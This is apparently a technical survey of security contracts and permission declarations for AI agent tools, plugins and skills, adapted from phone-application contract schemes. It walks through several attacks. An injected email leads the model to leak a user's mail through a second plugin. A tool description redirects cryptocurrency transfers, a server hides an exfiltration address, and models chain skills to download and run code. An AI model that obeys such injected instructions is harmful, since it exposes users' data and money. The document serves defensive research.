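According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin is a directory of skills, agents, MCP servers and hooks (code that runs when certain events occur). It usually has a manifest, `plugin.json`, with a name and optional details such as a version and a description. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists what the validator checks, including field types, whether paths exist and stay inside the plugin's folder, and whether MCP server entries are well formed. These checks catch mistakes in the manifest, but they don't compare it with what the plugin's code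 does.

In a plugin, an agent's author can make more specific declarations by listing the tools the agent may and may not use and setting a maximum number of turns. For security reasons, Anthropic does not let such an agent set its own permission mode or include its own hooks or MCP servers.

| Declaration | What it contains | Who writes it | What enforces it | Order, amounts or arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
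| MCP input schema | the arguments a tool accepts | server's developer | the server itself | arguments, and amounts within one call |
| MCP annotations | four yes-or-no hints | server's developer | nothing; hosts may use them to decide on prompts | none |
| MCP registry entry | description, package and network address | server's publisher | nothing that covers the tools' behaviour | none |
| Skill's `allowed-tools` | tools that need no confirmation | skill's author | depends on the host; does not block other tools | some arguments |
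| Claude Code plugin manifest | name, version, description and components | plugin's author | a check of the format only | none |
| Tool lists for a plugin's agent | tools the agent may and may not use | plugin's author | Claude Code | number of turns |

In every row of the table, the software's supplier writes the declaration, as with S3MS contracts. But only the tool lists for a plugin's agent have backing comparable to an S3MS signature, proof or monitor, because the host supplies the tools and can withhold them. No row has an entry for order, so none of these formats can express the strict contact-list rule.

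### Whether descriptions match the code

Shi and colleagues measured how often the description of an MCP tool disagrees with its code. They define an inconsistency in two parts. One is a difference between the function that the description claims and the function that the code performs. The other is any effect of the code that the description leaves out. If E_act is the set of actual effects and E_claim the set of declared effects, a tool avoids the second kind when

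E_act ⊆ E_claim.

A tool's behaviour should stay within its description, just as S3MS requires an application's behaviour to stay within its contract, except that the description is in English. In one example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

DCIChecker first collects the code that a tool can reach, following calls up to three levels deep and noting sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent, because the model tended to agree with whichever question it was asked. If the two answers conflict, a third prompt decides. On 400 tools from real servers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies,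 while the second found all of them but raised many false alarms.

The DCIChecker study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, perhaps often because the developer did not know that MCP's Python kit takes the description from a comment in the code. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools it could check, or about 11%. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers, and 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

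The true rate is probably somewhat higher. In the hand-labelled sample of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the passed ones were inconsistent. Applied to all the tools, those error rates would mean about 380 missed cases and about 75 false alarms, which brings the total to roughly 2,200, or 13%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only five misses. The same estimate implies that DCIChecker finds about 83% of inconsistencies in practice, compared with the 97% that the researchers report for their balanced sample.

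Most of the mismatches are not security problems. The most common type, at 35%, was a tool that does less than its description promises. This may disappoint a user, but the description is still a valid upper bound on what the tool does. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools, which is under 3% of those checked. These tools would break a contract, as would some tools with undeclared functions, and a user cannot recognise them from the description.

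### Skills that understate and overreach

Pandey and colleagues made a similar comparison for 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, which they scanned in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. Half of the skills could apparently run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials.

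Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, only 770 used `allowed-tools`, and 59% of those listed less than the skill could do. When Android permission lists were wrong, they usually included more than the app used. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since `allowed-tools` does not stop a skill from using tools it doesn't list.

The 59% figure shows that `allowed-tools` is a poor guide to what a skill can do, but it reveals little about whether authors are honest. The field only removes prompts, so an author who leaves a tool off the list breaks no rule. Doing so can be the cautious choice, because the host may then ask the user before the skill uses that tool. The rate also varied from 31% on skillsmp to 88% on ClawHub, so the overall figure depends on the mix of the two. The judgements behind it are hard to check because the researchers keep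 their scoring instructions private.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a skill does more than the user's request requires. One of their examples, "deep-work", tracks periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect network settings and command history.

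SkillScope looks for actions that don't fit a skill's stated purpose and generates realistic requests that would trigger them. It then runs the skill with and without the suspicious action. The action counts as excessive if the request did not authorise it, or if the task succeeds just as well without it. The researchers tested 68,312 skills and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, just under 10%. A manual check of 300 of these supported about 94% of the findings. Written instructions caused excessive actions in 5,541 of the skills and scripts did so in 1,498, with some skills having both. Analysing only program code, as the S3MS proofs do, would therefore have missed most cases.

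Their definition also shows a limit of any fixed declaration. If a user asks a skill to analyse a code repository and send the report to her team, sending it is correct, but it is excessive if she asks only for a local summary. A contract written when the skill ships cannot refer to her later request, so it has to allow sending in both cases.

### Changes after approval

Users approve a tool when they install it, but its provider can change it later. *ETDI* (2025) describes what it calls a rug pull, using an imaginary tool named "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After users approve the tool, the provider changes it to also search their documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version stay the same, and hosts typically don't recheck the full definition before each call, so users aren't asked to approve the tool again.

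An MCP server's list of tools can change over time. Under the July 2026 revision, a host can subscribe to notices of such changes, and the server must state how long each copy of the list stays fresh (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). These features help keep clients up to date, but a dishonest server can withhold notices. The notices also cover only the list of tools, not the code behind them.

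Legitimate changes to tools are common enough to make suspicious ones hard to notice. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. If a host asked for approval after every change, users would probably stop reading the prompts, as most Android users did with permission prompts.

Version numbers do not reliably reflect these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. The registry keeps a history of each server's description, package and network address, but not of its tool definitions, so the study could detect a server moving to a new address but not a tool changing its behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave changed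 answers, although every server reported the same version throughout.

The available remedies each cover part of the problem:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing version numbers | changes that the developer announces | unannounced changes |
| Storing a hash of the tool's definition at approval | any change to the name, description, schema or hints | a change to the code behind the same definition |
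| Storing a hash of the installed package | any change to code on the user's machine | anything on a remote server |
| Verifying the publisher's signature | changes by anyone else | harmful changes by the publisher |
| Repeating test calls | changed answers to those calls | hidden side effects and rare behaviour |

A hash works well for a tool that runs on the user's machine, because the host can compare the code with the copy the user approved. With a remote server, the host never has the code, so it can't make this comparison. The S3MS signature over code and contract would have the same problem, since the phone could check it only because the developer shipped the program.

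Repeating test calls is one of the few checks that work from outside a tool. ProbeID applied such a check to the recorded answers of 59 tools and caught three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded test call each, too few to tell a change from ordinary variation. More calls would help, but a host can safely repeat only calls that have no lasting effects. It could test a weather tool every day, but not a tool that sends text messages.

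*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, found that auditors miss too many new changes if they concentrate on rechecking servers that have changed before. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the auditor read and rechecking every server at intervals.

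## Could an agent tool carry a ConSpec-style contract?

A ConSpec contract could specify more about an agent tool than any of today's formats, because it can refer to arguments, amounts and the order of events. Such a contract suits plugins whose code runs on the user's own machine, where the host can confine the code to what the contract allows. With a remote server, the host can check only what the agent sends and receives.

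### From the phone to the agent host

Most parts of the S3MS scheme have a counterpart:

| S3MS | AI agent |
|---|---|
| application | tool, plugin or skill |
| phone | the host, which runs the model and forwards its calls |
| policy of the phone's owner or operator | rules of the user or her employer |
| security-relevant event | a tool call by the model, or an action by the tool's code |
| matching at installation | comparing a plugin's contract with the rules when the user adds it |
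| inlined monitor | a check at the tool call, or a sandbox around the tool |

The main difference is that a phone application's developer determined everything the application could do, whereas a plugin's developer writes its code but a language model decides when to call it and with what arguments. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the code and the model's decisions separately. A skill's scripts are ordinary programs, so a tool can analyse them and calculate an upper bound on their effects. The model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and random sampling, and analysing program code reveals nothing useful about it. Metere therefore assumes that the model may request anything, and has the host reject requests outside the skill's declared capabilities.

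A contract can thus cover a plugin's code, but a policy also has to cover the model's choices. For example, the developer of a mail plugin can truthfully state that it connects only to her server. But if the plugin can delete messages, she can't promise that the model will never use it to delete the wrong one.

The host also needs checks in two places. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists three points at which it can intercept a model's calls:

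- A hook inside the agent program sees the call, the agent that made it and the program's state, but every agent framework needs its own version.
- A relay between the host and the tool server sees all calls and results in a standard format, whatever the framework.
- A proxy between the host and the model's provider has to reconstruct the calls from web traffic, and may not be able to tell which of several agents made them.

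None of these would detect a connection that the tool's own code opens. For that, the host needs a barrier around the tool's process. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files, settings and network addresses the user has approved. On the phone, one inlined monitor did both jobs because the application's decisions and actions were in the same program.

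### A mail plugin with a contract

Suppose Alice wants to add a plugin called Postbox, which sorts her mail. Her host gives plugins two functions, `Mail.Read` to read a message and `Net.Send` to send data, and its sandbox blocks every other route to her mail or the network. Postbox analyses messages on its developer's server, so its contract allows that one address:

```
SCOPE Session
BEFORE Net.Send(string protocol, string host, string data) PERFORM
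    protocol.equals("https") && host.equals("api.postbox.example")
        -> { skip; }
```

The contract has no clause for `Mail.Read`, so Postbox may read any number of messages. Alice's policy is that once a plugin has read her mail, it may send data only to approved hosts:

```
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
    bool mailRead = false;
BEFORE Mail.Read(string id) PERFORM
    true -> { mailRead = true; }
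BEFORE Net.Send(string protocol, string host, string data) PERFORM
    !mailRead -> { skip; }
    protocol.equals("https") && host.equals("api.postbox.example")
        -> { skip; }
    protocol.equals("https") && host.equals("files.firm.example")
        -> { skip; }
```

This is Massacci and Siahaan's https rule for the contact list, with named hosts added. The guards compare the whole host name because a test for addresses that begin with "https://api.postbox.example" would also accept "https://api.postbox.example.attacker.net".

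To match the two, the host looks for a trace that the contract allows and the policy forbids. Before Postbox has read any mail, the policy allows every call, so there is nothing to find. Afterwards, the host has to ask whether one call could satisfy the contract's guard and fail both of the policy's remaining guards. Write p for the protocol and h for the host name:

p = "https" ∧ h = "api.postbox.example" ∧ ¬(p = "https" ∧ (h = "api.postbox.example" ∨ h = "files.firm.example"))

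No values make this true, so the contract matches and Postbox can run without a monitor for Alice's policy. Postbox still needs evidence that its code follows the contract. The simplest way to provide it is for the sandbox to let Postbox reach only the address in its contract.

Now suppose version 2 of Postbox also sends usage statistics to another company, so its contract has a second guard for "stats.tracker.example". The formula for this guard has a solution, and the counterexample has two events:

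1. Postbox reads a message.
2. It sends data to https://stats.tracker.example.

The match fails even if the data is harmless, such as a count of sorted messages, because the policy does not depend on what the data contains.

The fallback is to run version 2 with a monitor for Alice's policy. Postbox can send statistics until it reads its first message. After that, the monitor refuses calls to the tracker but still allows calls to Postbox's own server, so mail sorting continues if Postbox can handle the refusal. The container that Bühler and colleagues built would be stricter, because it fixes the permitted addresses when the server starts and would have to block the tracker from the beginning.

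### Two plugins and one model

Alice then adds Publisher, which posts text to any web address she gives the agent. Its contract forbids reading mail and puts no limit on sending:

```
SCOPE Session
BEFORE Mail.Read(string id) PERFORM
    false -> { skip; }
```

Publisher matches too, since the policy restricts sending only after a plugin has read mail. Alice asks her agent to summarise the day's messages:

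1. The model calls Postbox, which reads the messages and returns them.
2. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to post the others to an address at attacker.example.
3. The model follows the instruction and calls Publisher with the messages and the address.
4. Publisher sends them.

Each plugin has kept its contract and complied with the policy, but the agent has sent Alice's mail to a stranger. This can happen even if neither developer planned it.

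One remedy is to match the contracts of all installed plugins together, which would reveal the counterexample in which Postbox reads and Publisher sends. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, did a simplified version of this for 1,520 agent skills. They searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, and listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs they form did.

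Most of these alarms were false. When people checked 200 flagged cases, only about 18% were real risks, after weighting for how common each combination was. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. Someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs and could expect about two to be risky. She would get about ten warnings, and few users would keep reading them.

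Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use such a combination to download a program and run it. The results depended heavily on the model. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the calls in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when no skills were installed. The test gives little evidence of whether text hidden in an email would have the same effect as a direct request.

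The other remedy is to monitor all the tools together, with one security state for the whole conversation. Publisher's call in step 3 would then fail, because `mailRead` is already true. None of ConSpec's scopes covers a single conversation across several tools. A scope that did would still be too narrow for an agent that keeps notes between conversations, since it could write down a message today and post it tomorrow.

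The shared monitor would also stop Alice from posting a recipe after reading her mail. To allow that, it would have to determine whether the text came from a message. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which tool call produced each value and which later call used it. In its example, one skill in a self-driving system estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. A rule requires the system to validate the estimate first. Each call looks correct by itself, but the monitor detects that that particular estimate was never validated. However, a model can paraphrase a message, and a paraphrase is harder to trace to its source than a file is.

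### Code on someone else's server

If Postbox ran entirely on its developer's server, as many MCP servers do, Alice's host could not put it in a container or confirm that it contacts only one address.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows that even with access to the code, no algorithm can decide in advance, for every possible tool, whether the tool will ever cause a forbidden effect. S3MS avoided this limit by adding a monitor to programs it could not analyse. But a monitor has to run where the effects occur, and with a remote server they occur out of the host's reach.

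The best reply is that S3MS contracts did not cover remote computers either. MobileJam's contract limited it to one Yahoo address, but nothing in the scheme controlled what Yahoo did with the data. An agent host can likewise treat a remote tool as a destination, which requires no contract from the server's developer. Calling the tool sends arguments to its server, so Alice's policy can forbid the call once the agent has read her mail, unless the server is on her approved list.

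However, a remote tool often has more power than a website that receives data. If Alice has given a server access to her mailbox, the server can send mail in her name without the host's knowledge. A contract would not prevent this, but her mail provider could by giving the server read-only access.

### Arguments in free text

ConSpec guards can check who will receive an e-mail, but not whether its text reveals a colleague's salary. Much of what agents send is free-form text like this.

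A policy can often avoid judging the text. Dam and Lundblad give a rule that records the file the user last approved and allows an application to send only that file. Bühler and colleagues tested a server that claimed to report the time, but its description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. Their containers could not prevent this because the wallet tool had permission to make transfers. A similar rule that allows transfers only to the address the user last approved would have blocked the attack, but it would prompt the user for each new recipient.

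*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) is one of two other proposals that also base decisions on structured data. When a user installs a skill, a developer or a language model translates its English rules into a machine-readable policy, before any untrusted message arrives. The program that applies the policy never reads a message's free text. For a request to unlock a front door, it can check the sender's verified identity and the recorded state of the system, so a sender can't get the door unlocked merely by claiming to be the owner.

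*TraceGrant* (2026) derives the rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from the network. The rules specify the permitted tools, targets, arguments and number of calls. Unlike a fixed declaration, they can reflect the user's current request. But if the rules don't match the request, the agent either can't finish the task or has permission to do too much.

An agent can still send harmful text to a permitted recipient through a permitted tool. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes that the host check each call against an approved contract, but acknowledges that such checks do not catch every malicious intention. Other defences have to handle the cases these checks miss.

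### A shared vocabulary of events

Matching works only if contracts and policies use the same names for events. ConSpec does not restrict events that have no clause, so mismatched names are dangerous. If Postbox's developer wrote her contract about `Http.Post` and the host recorded network traffic as `Net.Send`, a policy about one name would not restrict the other. A host would have to reject any contract that used an unknown name.

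Bühler and colleagues derived a vocabulary of capabilities from existing systems. They found 16 uses of agents in the research literature, mapped each to Android permissions, and compared the result with the macOS permission model. They then added capabilities that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and access keys. The final list has 18 capabilities in five groups.

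This list can describe most servers, but it does little to separate safe ones from dangerous ones. Of the 296 popular MCP servers the researchers examined, 83.1% needed to send data over the network and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both, which lets a server leak files. These servers differ in which files they read and which addresses they contact. In AgentBound, the user approves those details when a server starts.

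Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, reached a similar conclusion about skills. Their permissions covered 99.93% of the protected objects, such as files and web pages, that 1,260 skills used. They analysed their system's errors and found that it needed finer rules, especially lists of allowed values for the riskiest permissions. ConSpec guards can express such lists.

A list of low-level actions also has no entry for "private mail". The host can detect a plugin reading a file or calling another tool, but someone has to specify which files and tools hold private messages. This is manageable for one user or company, which has only a few mail systems. Agreeing on a global vocabulary of private things would be much harder.

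### Who writes the contracts and who vouches for them

Developers made mistakes in permission lists and privacy labels, and ConSpec contracts are harder to write. Language models could do much of the writing. Bühler and colleagues used one model to draft five manifests from each server's code and another to combine them. Creating manifests for 296 servers, each in two vocabularies, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

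They posted 96 of the manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers to check them. About three-quarters did not reply. Of the 21 who reached a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a capability, partly because most servers clearly don't need most capabilities. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were entirely correct.

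In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability. If the manifest were enforced, part of the server would stop working, which is inconvenient but safe, and the developer would soon notice. These manifests only list capabilities, so the results don't show whether a model could correctly write the guards and counters of a ConSpec contract.

Someone also has to vouch that the code keeps its contract. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which runs synthetic tests on agents and compares their behaviour with the capabilities they declare. Red Hat developed it because the declarations that agents use to find each other weren't meant for enforcement. Tests can expose a false declaration, but they can't rule out behaviour that no test triggers.

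*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that a separate program check a skill's results against a contract, so that the agent does not judge its own success. It also notes that the user then has to trust the checker. S3MS had the same problem with certifiers.

Metere proposes proofs. His skills have one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the highest level, a skill comes with evidence that its behaviour stays within the declared capabilities, and the host rechecks the evidence without trusting whoever produced it. This evidence has three parts:

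- An analysis of each script computes a set of effects at least as large as the real one, and checks that the declaration covers it.
- A type checker rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared capability.
- A solver searches all short sequences of calls for a violation. With ten declared capabilities and sequences of eight calls, it has to consider 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences.

This is the closest match to the proofs that Dam and Lundblad attached to phone applications, and the host would need no certifier. It has had little testing so far. Metere published the software with 53 tests and a demonstration on a sample skill, but gave no figures for how many real skills would pass.

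For code on the user's machine, a sandbox avoids most of this work. If the host builds the sandbox from the contract, code that tries to exceed the contract fails, even if nobody has vouched for it. In one test by Bühler and colleagues, a server described as using Google Maps assembled a different address from character codes and tried to send its requests there. Someone reading the code could easily miss this, but the container blocked the connection.

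### Matching, enforcement or both

None of the proposals below is presented as a successor to security-by-contract. Bühler and colleagues model theirs on Android, and Li and colleagues build on Schneider's security automata. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) starts from "design by contract", a programming method that attaches conditions to individual routines, as Spec# does. Several proposals use "contract" for rules set by an agent's operator, which would be a policy in S3MS's terms.

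| Proposal | Who states the rules | Matching before use | Enforcement at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | server's developer; the user approves details | no, the user decides | yes, by a container |
| Pan and colleagues | skill's author, workspace and user | no, the host combines their rules | yes |
| Metere | skill's author | checks the code against the declaration, with no separate policy | yes |
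| Wang and colleagues | the researchers | yes, for sets of skills | no |
| Li and colleagues | skill's instructions and the operator | no | yes |
| Bhardwaj | whoever deploys the agent | no | yes |
| *ECM Contracts* (2026) | module's developer and the operator | yes, for permissions | yes |
| Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* | website's owner | no | optional |

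*ECM Contracts*, a paper on software modules for robots, comes closest to the whole scheme. The robot's system admits a module only if the operator's policy allows every permission the module requests, and it checks again at each call. For example, a navigation module may be installed but unusable while the robot's position estimate is too uncertain. The first check compares lists of permissions, so unlike ConSpec matching, it can't handle rules about the order of actions.

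Enforcement has produced most of the measured results. Li and colleagues tested their monitor on 152 recorded agent runs. It found 95.8% of the violations, and about one alarm in ten was false. On 216 further runs with published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations, including a defect in NVIDIA's skills that the maintainer acknowledged. A ConSpec monitor doesn't miss violations or raise false alarms when it checks its contract as written. The errors in Li and colleagues' tests probably arise in translating English instructions and raw tool calls into formulas. Their monitor also needs a complete record of tool calls and can't see inside an opaque script.

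Pan and colleagues tested their system against malicious instructions hidden in skills. It cut the share of successful attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill's other text, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. Roughly half of the previously successful attacks still worked, and the system used about 25% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

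Bhardwaj's contracts apply to the agent itself, and they are probabilistic because its behaviour varies from run to run. An agent satisfies a contract if its probability of compliance meets a set minimum, it stays within a set tolerance and it recovers from lapses within a set number of steps. Over 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents obeyed the strict rules 88% to 100% of the time, though 88% would be far too low for private mail. Monitored agents also detected 5.2 to 6.8 lesser violations per session that unmonitored agents missed, but that comparison is weak because an unmonitored agent has no means of detecting violations.

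*Agent Contracts* (2026) covers limits on resources and time. When an agent delegates work to others, "conservation laws" keep their combined budgets within the agent's own budget. This resembles reserving part of Alice's message allowance for each application, whereas ConSpec cannot divide a shared limit.

Marro and colleagues reverse the roles by having a website publish a file, `agent-permissions.json`, that lists what visiting agents may do there. It can forbid clicks on certain buttons, require a person's confirmation or limit posts to ten an hour. In S3MS terms this is a policy, and its rate limits resemble ConSpec counters. The file cannot stop an agent that ignores it, a deliberate choice to keep it simple enough for small websites. Their software library lets an agent's browser block forbidden clicks, but they report no measurements of how well it works or how many agents would use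 it. The file can also include instructions in English, which a malicious website could use to manipulate an agent.

### Would the host's own rules be enough?

The simplest alternative to contracts is for the host to check every call against its own policy, whatever the tool's developer has declared. In *LeanGuard* (2026), the host allows a call exactly when

(some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

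The host keeps a history of earlier calls, so Alice's rule would only need to permit sending data in general and prohibit sending it to unapproved hosts once the agent has read her mail. A theorem guarantees that every call the program allows meets the conditions. The agent therefore cannot break the policy, as long as the host observes its environment accurately and every consequential call passes through the check.

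Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that training a model to behave safely is not enough when it can run code, send messages and change databases, so the program around the model should enforce the rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the same approach with policies that the agent's owner signs, in a different system also named AgentBound.

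A large practical advantage of this approach is that it works with every existing tool and requires no extra work from developers. The S3MS researchers favored matching partly to avoid the overhead of monitoring, but that reason no longer applies because the overhead is small. Bhardwaj's checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action. Bühler and colleagues' container added 0.6 milliseconds or less to an average operation, and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started. They point out that each exchange with a language model takes far longer.

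The argument against contracts is strong for remote tools. The host can't verify a remote developer's contract, and its own policy already controls what the agent sends to the tool, so a contract would add only the developer's promise.

For tools on the user's machine, the host needs information that its policy doesn't contain. If the host runs Postbox in a sandbox, it has to know that Postbox needs api.postbox.example. Alice probably doesn't know this, but the developer does. The contract supplies the address, and the host matches the contract against her policy to check whether the address is allowed, so she doesn't have to answer a prompt.

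As on the phone, matching also shows in advance whether the policy will block an action. Without it, an agent might pay for a flight and only then find that the policy forbids the hotel's payment service. If the host matched the payment plugin's contract first, the agent could choose another plugin. The guarantee covers only the plugin's code, because the model can still request something that the policy forbids.

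Contracts may help most with updates, because developers change tools too often for users to review every change. A host could match each new contract against the old one and ask the user only when the new contract allows something more. It would still need to check the tool's description for changes, since a new description can mislead the model even if the contract stays the same. If Postbox 1.1 has the same contract as version 1.0, the host can keep the same sandbox and install the update without asking. If the update adds the tracker, the match fails before the new version has read any of Alice's mail.
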